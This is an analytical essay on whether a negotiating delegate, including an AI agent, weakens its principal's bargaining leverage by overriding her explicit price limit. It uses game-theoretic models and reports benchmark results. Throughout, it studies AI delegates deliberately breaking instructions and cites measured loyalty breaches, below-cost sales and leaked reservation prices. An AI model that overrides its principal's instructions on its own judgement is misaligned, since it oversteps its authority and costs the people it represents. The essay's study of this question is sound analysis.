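# How a Delegate's Willingness to Override Instructions Weakens the Commitment Value of Delegation

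## Stated limits, true reservation prices and overrides

People often bargain through somebody else. Lawyers settle claims for clients, union officials negotiate wages for members, and AI systems have begun to haggle for ordinary buyers and sellers. The person or organisation being represented is the principal, and the human or machine that negotiates for them is the delegate. The other side is the counterparty, who may also have a delegate. The principal usually gives the delegate a limit, which is the lowest price to accept when selling or the highest to pay when buying.

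The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining*, as part of a wider argument about bargaining power, that a principal can do better with a limit tougher than her real needs, provided that the counterparty sees the limit and believes it will hold. But a tough limit sometimes blocks a deal the principal would be glad to have, and a helpful delegate might then set the limit aside for her sake. If the counterparty expects this, he has less reason to meet the limit in the first place.

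### The bargaining range

A seller's true reservation price is the price at which she would be exactly as well off selling an item as keeping it. Suppose that price is $100, a buyer values the item at $200, and each of them knows both figures. The seller sends a delegate to negotiate and tells it to accept nothing under $180, which is her stated limit.

A reservation price depends on what a party can do without the deal. *More Terms in Negotiation*, a teaching note by Rowe at MIT, defines the reservation point as the point at which a party's best alternative becomes preferable to starting or continuing the negotiation. The seller's best alternative might be to sell to a dealer for $100. The bargaining range is the distance between the two sides' reservation points, so if the seller's is $100 and the buyer's is $200, the range is $100. The range would be negative if the buyer valued the item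 at only $90. No price would then suit both sides, and a delegate would have nothing to win or lose.

Every price strictly inside the range leaves both sides better off than no deal. At $180 the seller gains $80 and the buyer $20; at $105 the seller gains $5 and the buyer $95. *Reservation Point*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, concludes that if both parties would prefer some set of agreements to an impasse, they should settle. But this does not tell them which price to settle on, and it makes any particular price hard to defend.

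Suppose the seller bargains in person and announces that she will not go below $180. The buyer knows that selling at $150 would leave her $50 better off than not selling, so he can offer $150 and wait. She can likewise hold out for $180, since he would rather pay that than lose the item. Schelling observed that there is "no resting place" in such bargaining, because at least one of them would have been willing to retreat from whatever point they reach, and the other knows this.

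Both sides know the values here, including that the item is worth $100 to the seller. The $180 limit therefore cannot work by misleading the buyer about that value, as a high asking price can in ordinary haggling, where each side often hides its own reservation price and guesses at the other's. If the limit raises the price, it does so by changing what the buyer expects the delegate to do.

### A limit as a report and a limit as a commitment

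A principal can state a limit to report what she values or to influence the counterparty. The case for overriding the limit depends heavily on which purpose she had in mind.

A stated limit can be a report of the seller's reservation price, and that report can be mistaken. Suppose she tells her delegate to take nothing less than $180 for the item, only because she believes a shop down the road will pay that much. The delegate then learns that the shop has closed and that her best remaining alternative is the dealer at $100. If the buyer now makes a final offer of $150, refusing it costs her $50. By accepting the offer, the delegate corrects her mistake about the facts and gives her what she wanted all along.

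Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out a general version of this argument in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a human and a robot share the goal of her doing well, but only she knows what she values. She gives orders but sometimes makes mistakes. In the version they simulate, she is more likely to order better actions. The robot treats each order as evidence about her values and takes the action that scores best on its current estimate. Its "autonomy advantage" is the expected reward from its own choice minus that from obeying. With a correct model of the human, the best such robot never has a negative advantage, and blind obedience is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational.

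That result is sound for reports, but the model has no counterparty. The reward depends on the state of the world and the robot's action, and nobody else hears the order or adjusts to it, so the order's only value is the information it carries.

A strategic limit is a stated limit that the principal sets tougher than her true reservation price in order to influence the counterparty. It is a form of commitment, meaning a visible and hard-to-reverse restriction on one's own later choices, made to change what others do. Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Merely saying that he will pay no more is unconvincing, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he really would refuse it. A seller who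 can see the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The seller in the running example has done something weaker. She has made no bet, so her true reservation price is still $100, and a sale at $150 would still leave her $50 ahead. She has changed only who answers the buyer. If the delegate really will refuse $150, and the buyer knows it, he must choose between paying $180 and going without, and paying $180 leaves him $20 better off. (Schelling counted a delegate with visible, inflexible instructions among the standard means of commitment.) The limit's commitment value is the extra gain the seller gets because the buyer believes it. If haggling in person would have brought her $150, for instance, the commitment value is $30. All of it depends on the delegate following its instructions, since nothing else stops a sale at a lower price.

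The argument for correcting a mistaken report therefore does not apply here. The seller and the buyer both already know about the gap between $180 and $100 that the delegate notices, and that gap is the reason for the instruction.

The two uses also call for opposite treatment of the number. A principal who tells her delegate her true reservation price normally wants it kept secret. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) is a benchmark in which AI delegates negotiate for simulated principals against a scripted counterparty, which offers exactly the principal's reservation value once a delegate has disclosed it. Liu scored each deal from 0, for an agreement at the principal's limit, to 1, for the best terms a faithful delegate could reach. A careful rule-based delegate averaged 0.70, but after Liu added one sentence disclosing the reservation value, it averaged 0.00. A principal with a strategic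 limit wants it disclosed, because it cannot influence a buyer who never hears it. If the buyer offers exactly the disclosed number, a seller who reveals her true limit of $100 gains nothing from the deal, while one who states a strategic limit of $180 gets the $180 she wanted. Liu did not test strategic limits, so this last point is inferred from how the scripted counterparty works.

None of this helps a delegate that has only the instruction "accept nothing under $180". The seller may have said it because she is wrong about the shop or because she wants to move the buyer. She may also have started from an honest figure and padded it as a tactic. In practice, delegates often have little else to go on. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, delegates running on the company's Claude AI models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees. They worked from interviews of under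 ten minutes and did not check back before closing a deal. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. They may have valued their belongings more, or they may have raised the prices as part of the aggressive approach. An asking price is an opening position, not a limit, but a minimum price given in the same interview would be open to the same doubt.

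A delegate that assumes every stated limit is a true reservation price will misread a seller who has a $100 alternative and turns down $150. It will conclude that she has miscalculated or that the item is secretly worth $180 to her, and neither is true of the seller in the example. Milli and colleagues found a related failure. In their model, a robot whose picture of the human leaves out things she cares about obeys less than it should, and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. They recommended that imperfect systems err on the side of obedience.

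### What counts as an override

An override occurs when a delegate deliberately accepts terms its instructions forbid because it judges that the principal would reflectively endorse them. Reflective endorsement is the approval she would give to an outcome after informed and careful thought. Her relief or annoyance on first hearing the price does not settle whether she would endorse the sale. She might also approve of one sale but disapprove of the general rule that produced it.

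Suppose the seller learns that her delegate has sold the item for $150. This could have happened in several ways, only one of which is an override.

The delegate may simply have lost track of the limit, or given way under pressure without any view about what its principal would want. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of AI delegates trading with each other in consumer markets, documents such errors, including buying delegates that exceeded their budgets. One model, o4-mini, was flawless at every other budget level but occasionally agreed to sell below cost when the buyer's budget was low and the price pressure extreme. A below-cost sale leaves the seller worse off than no sale, unless she has some reason to want one, so it is hard to see it as a judgement about what she would endorse.

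An agent has some room to interpret vague instructions, but "nothing under $180" clearly rules out a sale at $150. Had the seller said "try for something like $180", a sale at $150 might be a fair reading of her wishes. Section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American agency law reproduced in Open Casebook, gives an agent authority for acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. The casebook illustrates the limit of this authority with an agent told to fix some brakes, who could not reasonably take that as permission to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

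The seller may have changed her mind and told the delegate so. In a transcript from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a delegate dividing $100 concedes $43 after its counterpart refuses to move. The user had already told it to concede $43 if the counterpart would not take $42, and the delegate still asks the user to approve the exact deal before it becomes final. The user is present throughout and makes the decision, so the delegate is following instructions when it concedes. Principals can also tighten their limits. They do so partway through in 30 per cent of Liu's situations, and 13 per cent of the agreements that AI delegates reached after such a change met only the old limit.

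The last possibility is that the delegate is disloyal. A delegate paid only when a sale closes has a motive to accept $150 whatever the seller thinks, and Schelling noted that some agents' rewards depend more on reaching agreement than on the terms. A delegate who accepts $150 as a favour to the buyer is also disloyal. To an outsider, disloyalty can look just like an override, especially if the delegate says afterwards that it acted in the seller's interests.

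The sale is an override only if the delegate knew that the $180 limit still applied and that it ruled out $150, and accepted because it judged that the seller would approve. If the delegate misjudged her wishes, the sale is a bad override, but still an override.

Good motives do not make an override lawful. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) lists separate duties to act loyally for the principal's benefit and to comply with all her lawful instructions, so a loyal delegate can still breach the duty to comply. Believing that she would be pleased does not by itself give the delegate authority, because the Restatement requires the belief to accord with what the principal has conveyed to the agent, and this seller conveyed the opposite. Liu instead scores any agreement below the principal's current limit as a breach of loyalty, whatever the delegate's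 reason. Across the 17 models in the benchmark, such breaches occurred in 1 to 26 per cent of episodes, but these figures do not measure how many were deliberate and for the principal's sake.

### The override rule

To see how overriding affects the seller's leverage, suppose the delegate knows her true reservation price of $100 and tries to get $180, but will accept any final offer that leaves her at least $20 better off than no deal. The lowest price an overriding delegate will accept, its override floor, is therefore $100 + $20 = $120.

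The $20 margin is an assumption, but some margin is reasonable because the seller gains nothing at $100, and few principals would want a delegate to break an instruction to earn them a dollar. The word "final" means that the delegate keeps to the limit while it still has a chance of $180, and gives way only when it would otherwise lose the sale.

| Final offer | Seller's gain over no deal | Buyer's gain over no deal | Delegate that keeps to the limit | Delegate with the override rule |
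|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | $10 | $90 | Refuses | Refuses |
| $120 | $20 | $80 | Refuses | Accepts |
| $150 | $50 | $50 | Refuses | Accepts |
| $180 | $80 | $20 | Accepts | Accepts |

In every row, the override rule does at least as well for the seller as the rigid limit, and at $120 and $150 it does better. But each row holds the buyer's offer fixed, when in fact the buyer chooses his offer based on what he expects the delegate to accept. If the delegate will refuse anything below $180, the buyer's best choice is to pay $180. If he knows the delegate will take $120 rather than lose the sale, and he can make a final offer, he has no reason to go above $120. The claim to be tested is that a known willingness to override therefore destroys the commitment value of the stated limit and costs this seller $60 on a sale that a rigid delegate would have closed at $180.

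## How delegation to a bound agent creates bargaining power

The seller can lose $60 through a known override only if the buyer would otherwise have believed that her delegate would refuse $150. She can't convince him just by saying so, because she would say the same thing if it were false. Schelling observed that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one. A doctor can vouch for someone's health and an auditor for a firm's costs, but nobody can produce honest evidence that a house is worth only $16,000 to a buyer who would pay $20,000. Schelling advised that buyer to make the claim true. The buyer could move his business away from the neighbourhood so that the house lost its value to him, but he would then be no better off than if he had paid the higher price. The bet described earlier works better because it costs him nothing if the seller gives in.

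Schelling argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He described two ways a delegate can help a principal do this. The delegate can carry instructions that nobody can change in time, or it can have incentives of its own that make it tougher than the principal. Only the first depends on the delegate's obedience, so overrides threaten the two arrangements differently.

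### Instructions that nobody can change in time

Suppose the buyer of the house is an agent whose board of directors has authorised him to pay at most $16,000. Under their rules, the directors cannot meet again for several months, and the agent cannot exceed his authority. If the seller knows all this, he can sell at $16,000 or keep the house. The agent and the directors may regret the limit during the talks, but none of them can change it.

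Schelling gave several other examples. A messenger may carry an offer that expires before he could travel home for new orders. American officials negotiating under a statute can point out that Congress will not reconvene in time to change it. Without the statute, Schelling thought, they might be unable to hold any position, because their partners would expect them to concede rather than end the talks. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and lock. Yale had a rule that instructors could not change a recorded grade. The rule protects a soft-hearted instructor as well as a stern one, since a student who wins him over still cannot get the grade changed.

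According to Schelling, a commitment creates bargaining power only if the counterparty sees and understands it. Otherwise, the principal has given up her flexibility for nothing. She must also be unable to reverse the commitment, but only while the negotiation lasts. Congress, for example, can eventually change a law, but that does not help a foreign government that needs an agreement this month.

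The timing of a commitment also matters. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes a firm offer first wins, because the other party can only take it or leave it. Usher (2008), in *Mysterious Bargaining*, takes the core of Schelling's essay to be that either party would be rational to concede to such a demand, so the parties' valuations alone cannot determine the price. If the two bargain by letter, however, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and no sale occurs. The same would happen to the seller in the running example if the buyer had already sent a delegate who could not go above $120. The seller's minimum must also leave the buyer some gain. At $180 he still gains $20, but a minimum of $210 would end the talks. Schelling warned of this risk of stalemate and added that neither side can be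 entirely sure how strong a commitment is.

A contract that looks binding may also fail because the counterparty can buy off the person who holds it. The seller of the house can offer the man who took the buyer's bet a modest sum to cancel it, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. The man would collect nothing from a sale at that price, so he does better to take the money. The buyer can then pay more without a penalty. Schelling concluded that most contractual commitments only change where the bargaining takes place and who does it. The principal hopes that the new person will be harder to reach or have less reason to give way. If the counterparty can bring everyone with an interest into the talks, the bargaining range is as wide as it was before. Schelling suggested betting with many people at once, since buying them all off might be too expensive.

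If a delegate can set aside the seller's limit, the buyer does not have to find or pay a third party to get around it. He only has to convince the delegate, whom he is already talking to, that the seller would approve.

### Delegates who are tougher than their principals

The other arrangement needs no instructions, because the agent has its own reasons to be stubborn. In Schelling's example, an insurance company negotiating a settlement after a car accident can threaten to sue more effectively than a private citizen can. The company is free to settle on any terms, but it has to think of its reputation in later accidents, so the other side expects it to carry out the threat. Schelling also mentioned an agent whose salary depends on carrying out a threat and who bears none of the further costs. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) later noted a military version in proposals for "nuclear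 sharing", which rested partly on the thought that a threat to retaliate is more credible in the hands of whoever is most determined to carry it out.

Monetary policy is a well-known example. Workers and employers agree wages before they know what inflation will be. Once wages are fixed, a central banker who shares society's concern for jobs is tempted to let prices rise faster, which makes labour cheaper and encourages hiring. Wage-setters expect this and ask for higher wages, so society gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can do better by appointing someone who cares more about stable inflation, relative to employment, than society itself does. Even if this banker is free to set policy as she likes, wage-setters expect lower inflation because they know her preferences.

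When the economy suffers a large supply shock, such as a sudden loss of oil imports, this banker will keep inflation stable even if jobs are lost, and employment will vary more than society would like. Rogoff found that the ideal banker therefore puts a large but finite weight on inflation. More generally, a principal who wants a tough delegate can still choose one that is too tough.

So full discretion does not have to weaken a principal. Suppose the seller in the running example leaves the sale to a friend who admires the item, would rather keep it than see it go for less than $180, and may accept any price he likes. Knowing that the friend is free to take $150 does not help the buyer, because the friend does not want to take it. Discretion weakens the seller's position only when the delegate is inclined to concede. A delegate that overrides instructions for the seller's sake is inclined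 to concede whenever her limit is strategic, and the better it understands her, the more it bargains as she would in person.

### Managers with a reason to be aggressive

Economists began to build formal models of tough delegates in the 1980s. Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987) applied the idea to firms whose owners leave decisions to managers. Merzoni (2008), in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, describes a version in which two firms sell the same product, each manager decides how much to make, and the price falls as total output rises. An owner can base her manager's pay on profit alone or on a mixture of profit and revenue. The mixture makes the manager act as if production cost less than it does, so he produces more. A rival who knows this produces less, because adding to that larger output would push the price down further.

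The table shows who gains in an example where the price is $160 minus the total number of units sold and each unit costs $40 to make. An "aggressive" manager is one whose owner has chosen the best mixture of profit and revenue for the situation. When only firm A has such a manager, that mixture is one quarter profit and three quarters revenue. The table lists profits before the managers' pay.

| Aggressive managers | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
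|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 40 | 40 | $80 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Firm A only | 60 | 30 | $70 | $1,800 | $900 |
| Both firms | 48 | 48 | $64 | $1,152 | $1,152 |

Firm A's owner gains $200 by hiring a manager who cares less about profit than she does. If B's owner does the same, both earn less than they would have without aggressive managers. Merzoni concludes more generally that a principal is always better off when she alone can delegate strategically, but may be worse off when everyone can. A bargainer should therefore be careful about assuming that commitment through a delegate will benefit her, since her counterparty may also have one.

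These results require each side to know the other manager's actual incentives. In the table's last row, either owner would like to tell her manager privately to go back to maximising profit. If her rival thought she could do that, he would ignore the published contract. According to Merzoni, economists usually assume that owner and manager cannot change the contract secretly. He considers this a strong assumption because both of them want to drop the agreement.

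Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) extended the idea with target contracts, under which a delegate's reward depends on getting the principal a specified payoff. They showed that principals could use such contracts to reach any efficient outcome, meaning one where no party can do better without another doing worse. The result requires that every principal can hire a delegate under a visible contract that nobody can renegotiate, and that the delegates' effort and honesty are not in question. Merzoni objects that the result would fail if principals had to motivate effort, because a target contract pays the delegate the same amount for a wide range of actions.

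### A minimum price for a seller's delegate

*Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* (Cai and Cont, 2001) models a case very close to the running example. A seller hires a delegate to sell one item. She does not know what the buyer is willing to pay, but the delegate finds out on meeting the buyer. If she knew, she could use a target contract to demand the buyer's full valuation. Cai and Cont consider what she can achieve with a minimum price instead.

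The delegate receives a fixed payment in advance and a commission on whatever he obtains above the minimum. If he sells for less, he owes the seller money. With a minimum of $180 and a commission of 25 per cent, he earns $2.50 on a sale at $190 and owes $7.50 on a sale at $150. The buyer can see the contract and therefore knows that the delegate would rather walk away than sell at $150.

The two then make alternating offers. Each time one of them rejects an offer, there is a small chance that the talks collapse for good. Let *V* be the buyer's valuation, *M* the minimum price, *x* the price the delegate proposes and *y* the price the buyer proposes. In equilibrium, each proposes a price that leaves the other just willing to accept:

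- The buyer is indifferent when *V − x* = (1 − *p*) × (*V − y*), where *p* is the chance of collapse if he says no.
- The delegate is indifferent when *y − M* = (1 − *q*) × (*x − M*), where *q* is the chance of collapse if he says no.

The fixed payment and the commission rate both cancel out of the delegate's condition, so neither affects the price. Solving the two equations gives

*x* = *M* + *r* × (*V − M*), where *r* = *p* / [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

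The delegate gets the minimum *M* plus a share *r* of the gap between *M* and the buyer's valuation. When the two risks of collapse are small and equal, *r* is about one half. Without a minimum, the seller's true reservation price replaces *M*, so the price in the running example is $100 + ½ × $100 = $150. With a minimum of $180, the price is $180 + ½ × $20 = $190. The minimum's commitment value is therefore $40, and each extra dollar on the minimum raises the price by 50 cents. The price in the earlier example was $180 because the buyer could make a final offer, which left the delegate no share of the remaining $20.

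The $190 figure depends on this bargaining procedure. Usher argues that such models are too far from people's experience of bargaining to justify conclusions about the terms they will reach. The direction of the effect rests on a weaker assumption, that a buyer who wants the item must offer at least what the delegate will accept.

The minimum carries a cost when the seller is unsure of the buyer's valuation. If it turns out to be below the minimum, there is no sale, even if both would have gained from one. Cai and Cont measure prices from the seller's own cost, so that a sale at price *M* is worth *M* to her. Her best minimum, where it lies inside the range of possible valuations, satisfies

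(1 − *r*) × (share of buyers who value the item above *M*) = *M* × (density of buyers at *M*).

The left side is what she gains by raising the minimum slightly, because everyone who still buys pays more. The right side is what she loses from buyers who are driven away. If valuations vary little, she does best to set the minimum at the lowest possible valuation and lose no sales. If they vary widely, she will accept some lost sales to get a higher price on the rest.

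In Cai and Cont's main numerical example, valuations are spread evenly between 10 and 950, and the delegate can work to improve his share. The best minimum lies between 365 and 390, depending on how burdensome the delegate finds effort. The seller's expected payoff rises from 169.6 to 281.33, while the buyer's falls from 256 to 115. About 39 per cent of meetings end without a deal, which wastes about 16 per cent of the total gains from trade. The seller accepts her share of that waste because lowering the minimum for everyone would lose her more in price than it would gain her in sales.

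Cai and Cont also found that when effort improves the delegate's bargaining position, the seller should give more able delegates a lower minimum. A skilled negotiator already captures much of the range, so a high minimum adds less to the price and still loses sales. This supports setting a capable delegate's minimum lower in advance, but not letting the delegate go below it, because even the lower minimum raises the price only if the buyer expects it to hold.

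They suggest that car dealers use something like this contract. American salespeople typically earned 25 to 30 per cent of the gross profit on a car, calculated from the invoice price. But the manufacturer usually returns 2 to 3 per cent of that price to the dealer after the sale, or $600 to $900 on a $30,000 invoice, and often adds other discounts. The dealership could therefore profit from some sales below invoice, but its salespeople do not want to make them. Their pay thus enforces the invoice price as a strategic limit.

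Pay can enforce the minimum only if the delegate cares about pay. A delegate who cared only about the seller's interests would disregard the commission and accept $150 if the alternative was no sale. Cai and Cont's delegate wants to maximise his earnings minus the cost of his effort, and this self-interest makes the minimum binding.

### When the counterparty cannot see the contract

Buyers seldom get to read a delegate's contract. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) reports a result by Katz (1991) that seems to rule out any bargaining advantage from delegation in this case. If nobody outside can see the contract, the possible Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same with delegation as without it. (A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.) The intuition is that a hidden instruction cannot affect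 the buyer's offer, and whatever he offers, the seller does best with a delegate who responds as she would.

Koçkesen and Ok argue that Katz's result leaves room for commitment when people act in sequence and the counterparty can at least see that he faces a delegate. In their example, a proposer makes one offer and a responder accepts or rejects it. A low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer reverses those amounts. Rejection leaves both with nothing. A responder who plays for herself will take $1 over nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

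The responder can now hire a delegate. A "tough" contract pays the delegate for rejecting low offers and accepting high ones, while a "weak" contract pays him for accepting either. If the proposer can see that the contract is tough, he makes the high offer. The responder gains from hiring the delegate if the delegate's fee and the other hiring costs total less than $4.

If the proposer sees the delegate but not the contract, he has to guess whether the delegate is weak or tough. A low offer earns him $5 from a weak delegate and nothing from a tough one, while a high offer earns him $1 from either. He therefore makes the low offer whenever he thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the delegate is weak. This belief can sustain an equilibrium in which the responder never hires a delegate.

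Koçkesen and Ok find that equilibrium implausible. A responder who hires a weak delegate gets the same $1 she could get by playing the game herself, minus the delegate's fee. The proposer should therefore infer that any responder who hires a delegate has hired a tough one. Koçkesen and Ok extend this reasoning to a wide class of sequential games, provided that hiring is cheap enough and that principal and delegate do not renegotiate after the game begins.

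The inference depends on the proposer seeing no other reason to hire a delegate. Koçkesen and Ok assume that the delegate has no special skill or information and only makes decisions. But a seller may use an AI delegate to save time haggling, so the buyer learns little about her instructions from her decision to delegate. He has to rely on what the delegate tells him. Cai and Cont note that a delegate with a hidden contract is tempted to claim a minimum price close to the buyer's valuation, which may make such claims worthless.

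### What happens in experiments

Experimental evidence that delegation creates commitment is mixed. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) studied an ultimatum game, the kind of game Koçkesen and Ok describe. Proposers who used a delegate got a larger share, whether delegation was compulsory or optional. Fershtman and Gneezy do not attribute this to commitment. A proposer in this game already makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so a delegate can add little commitment.

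The result for responders is more relevant to a seller waiting for offers. Unobserved delegation reduced the responder's share because proposers, who could not see the delegate's terms, thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok's reasoning implies that the proposer should instead take the hiring of a delegate as a sign of toughness. If proposers outside this experiment also assume that delegates are soft, a principal whose delegate's terms are hidden has to overcome that assumption before her stated limit can have any effect.

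*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) describes a test of the theory that owners gain by making their managers more aggressive. Owners in a two-firm market could pay their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales, which encourages aggression. The theory predicts that owners will choose the bonus, but they rarely did. This was sensible because managers did not behave as predicted when the two firms had different contracts. An owner gains from an aggressive manager only if her rival's manager backs off, and she cannot count on that.

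Delegation may also make agreement harder. Schotter et al. (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, observed that face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory but often seems to break down in the real world. They suspected that the difference lies in who does the bargaining, and found substantially more inefficiency when agents bargained in place of their principals. Cai and Cont's model gives reason to expect some loss of this kind, since a binding minimum sometimes blocks a worthwhile sale, though agents can also lose deals for other reasons.

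People also lie about whether they have delegated. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an ultimatum experiment with three players, in which the proposer could make the decision himself or delegate it to a third party. He could then send the responder a message about what he had done, which the responder could not check. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and claimed that the third party had made it. A seller who has bound herself must therefore distinguish her claim from a false one.

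Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, list as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less inclined to cooperate or be honest. They propose laboratory and online experiments in which humans and AI agents interact repeatedly. A test of commitment would also need a counterparty who judges whether the delegate will hold firm, which Liu's scripted counterparty did not do.

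## Why a known override undoes the stated limit

Suppose the buyer does not have to guess what kind of delegate he faces. He knows that the item is worth $100 to the seller, he has read her instruction to accept nothing under $180, and he knows that her delegate will disregard it for any final offer of $120 or more. The argument that the instruction then fails has five premises:

1. The limit is strategic. The seller set it above her true reservation price to move the buyer.
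2. If she faced a final offer between the override floor and the limit, she would prefer the sale to no sale.
3. The delegate accepts such an offer because she would prefer it.
4. The buyer knows that the delegate will do this.
5. The buyer can make such an offer, and the delegate believes him when he calls it final.

Game theorists solve problems like this by backward induction, working out what the last person to move will do and then what the person before will do in response. Here the delegate moves last. If the final offer is $120, accepting gains the seller $20 and refusing gains her nothing, so the delegate accepts. The buyer, who moves just before, would gain $20 by offering $180 and $80 by offering $120. He offers $120, and the seller's gain falls from $80 to $20. The $180 limit doesn't affect his offer, which would still be $120 if she had written $150 or $199.

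More rounds of talks do not help her. *Schelling on bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, analyses a person who makes a threat that would hurt him to carry out. In each period the victim chooses how much to pay him, and he then decides whether to carry it out. In the last period he will not, since doing so would only hurt him, so the victim pays nothing. Both can foresee this in the period before, so the victim pays nothing then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The seller's refusal is a threat of this kind, because turning down a final $120 costs her $20.

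### Why both sides want a failed threat undone

Schelling reached much the same conclusion without a formal model. A threat is meant to stop the other side from doing something. Once they have done it anyway, the commitment is the only reason left to carry out the threat, and both sides would like to undo the commitment. He saw the same thing in an ordinary bargaining stalemate. When the buyer makes a final offer of $120, the limit has already failed to get $180. Refusing would cost the seller $20 and the buyer $80, so neither wants the delegate to refuse.

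This is why Schelling thought a threat should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". Any loophole that the other side can see weakens the threat before anyone has to carry it out. If the limit is vague, the other side can expect that both sides will later want to conclude that nobody crossed it. He described a 1950 American plan to give more aid to Marshall Plan countries with sound policies and less to the others. The agency in charge had not fixed the base amounts, and fixing them would take judgement, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or penalised any country. The plan was therefore not very believable.

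The seller's limit is precise, but the override rule replaces it with a judgement about her interests. The buyer can make the same judgement before he offers anything.

Schelling also borrowed the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that one party to an accident may lose the power to prevent it before the other does. If a driver speeds up until he cannot stop, and the other driver sees this, the other driver has to give way. A commitment in bargaining likewise leaves the counterparty with the last chance to make a deal. A buyer facing a rigid delegate must pay $180 or lose the item, but one who knows the delegate will override the limit can offer less and rely on the delegate to save the sale.

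A delegate can undo the limit while staying loyal to the seller. It takes no bribe and does the buyer no favours, and when it accepts $120 the seller is better off than if it had refused. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling explained that a threat is hard to believe when the person making it can still back out, which is why people leave some threats to thugs or to military commanders whose motives everyone knows. A delegate that wants whatever the seller would want at the moment of decision restores her ability to back out.

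### An override as a renegotiation

Economists have studied a case closely related to the override, in which the principal and delegate can rewrite their contract during the talks. *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) uses the same kind of game as Koçkesen and Ok, except that a low offer gives the proposer 2 and the responder 1, and a high offer reverses those amounts.

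Suppose the responder hires a delegate under a contract that rewards him for rejecting the low offer, and the proposer makes that offer anyway. The responder and her delegate now have 1 to share if he accepts and nothing if he rejects, so they rewrite the contract and he accepts. The proposer foresees this and therefore makes the low offer. If the responder and delegate can renegotiate freely and both know what the proposer offered, delegation gains the responder nothing, even if the proposer could read the original contract.

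The commitment can survive if the principal cannot see the offer. In a later version of the paper, *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (2009), Gerratana and Koçkesen mention a seller who can tell whether her agent has sold an item but not the exact price. In the bargaining game, the delegate might collect whatever the responder would have received and owe the principal 2 if he accepts an offer or 0.5 if he rejects it:

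| Offer | Delegate's payoff if he accepts | Delegate's payoff if he rejects | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | Accepts |
| Low | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | Rejects |

After a low offer, the delegate could propose to pay the principal 0.75 if she lets him accept it, which would leave them both better off. But he might make the same proposal after a high offer, hoping to keep the difference. In the equilibrium that Gerratana and Koçkesen construct, she suspects this and therefore refuses any new contract that pays her less than 2. The proposer knows that she will refuse, so the commitment holds and he makes the high offer. According to the later paper, this works only if nobody can verify the proposer's offer afterwards.

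An overriding delegate never has to deal with that suspicion, because it has seen the offer and decides for the seller without asking her. In effect, it plays both parts in the renegotiation. It also does not have to break off the talks. Bester and Sákovics, in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, study a seller whose intermediary can interrupt bargaining with the buyer to renegotiate his contract, and they find that the time this takes preserves part of the commitment. A delegate that has authorised itself to accept $120 causes no such delay, so that part of the commitment is lost too.

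### When the limit is an honest figure

The override rule does no harm if the seller set her $180 limit because the item is worth that much to her, not as a tactic. The delegate refuses $150 because the seller would refuse it too, and a buyer who knows this pays $180.

A delegate cannot assume that its principal is honest with it just because they are on the same side. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), a paper on automated delegates, cites models by Kolumbus and Nisan in which a principal can gain by misreporting to the learning program that acts for her.

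An honest limit can also be wrong. An override saved $50 for the seller who was counting on the closed shop, but only because the buyer's offer was fixed at $150. A buyer who knew that the delegate would follow the mistaken instruction would have had to offer $180. Schelling noted that someone making a threat may pretend to underestimate how much carrying it out would hurt him, since a person who really made that mistake would go ahead. This seller's mistake is real and gives her the same leverage as a deliberate strategic limit, but she loses that leverage if the buyer knows the delegate would override the instruction.

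The argument therefore applies whenever the seller's limit is above her true reservation price, whether or not she had a tactical motive for setting it there. An honest limit is exempt if it is accurate.

### How far the seller would prefer the deal

The seller in the running example might refuse $120 because she feels insulted by that price for an item the buyer values at $200. Schelling allowed that the seller of the house might similarly be so enraged by the buyer's tactics that he would keep the house out of spite. If careful thought confirms that she would rather keep the item than take less than $140, her true reservation price is $140, and the same $20 margin puts the override floor at $160. Her resentment raises the price, but the buyer still has no reason to offer $180.

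She might also forbid overrides because accepting such offers encourages more of them. She could object to a general rule of allowing overrides for this reason and still prefer each sale to no sale.

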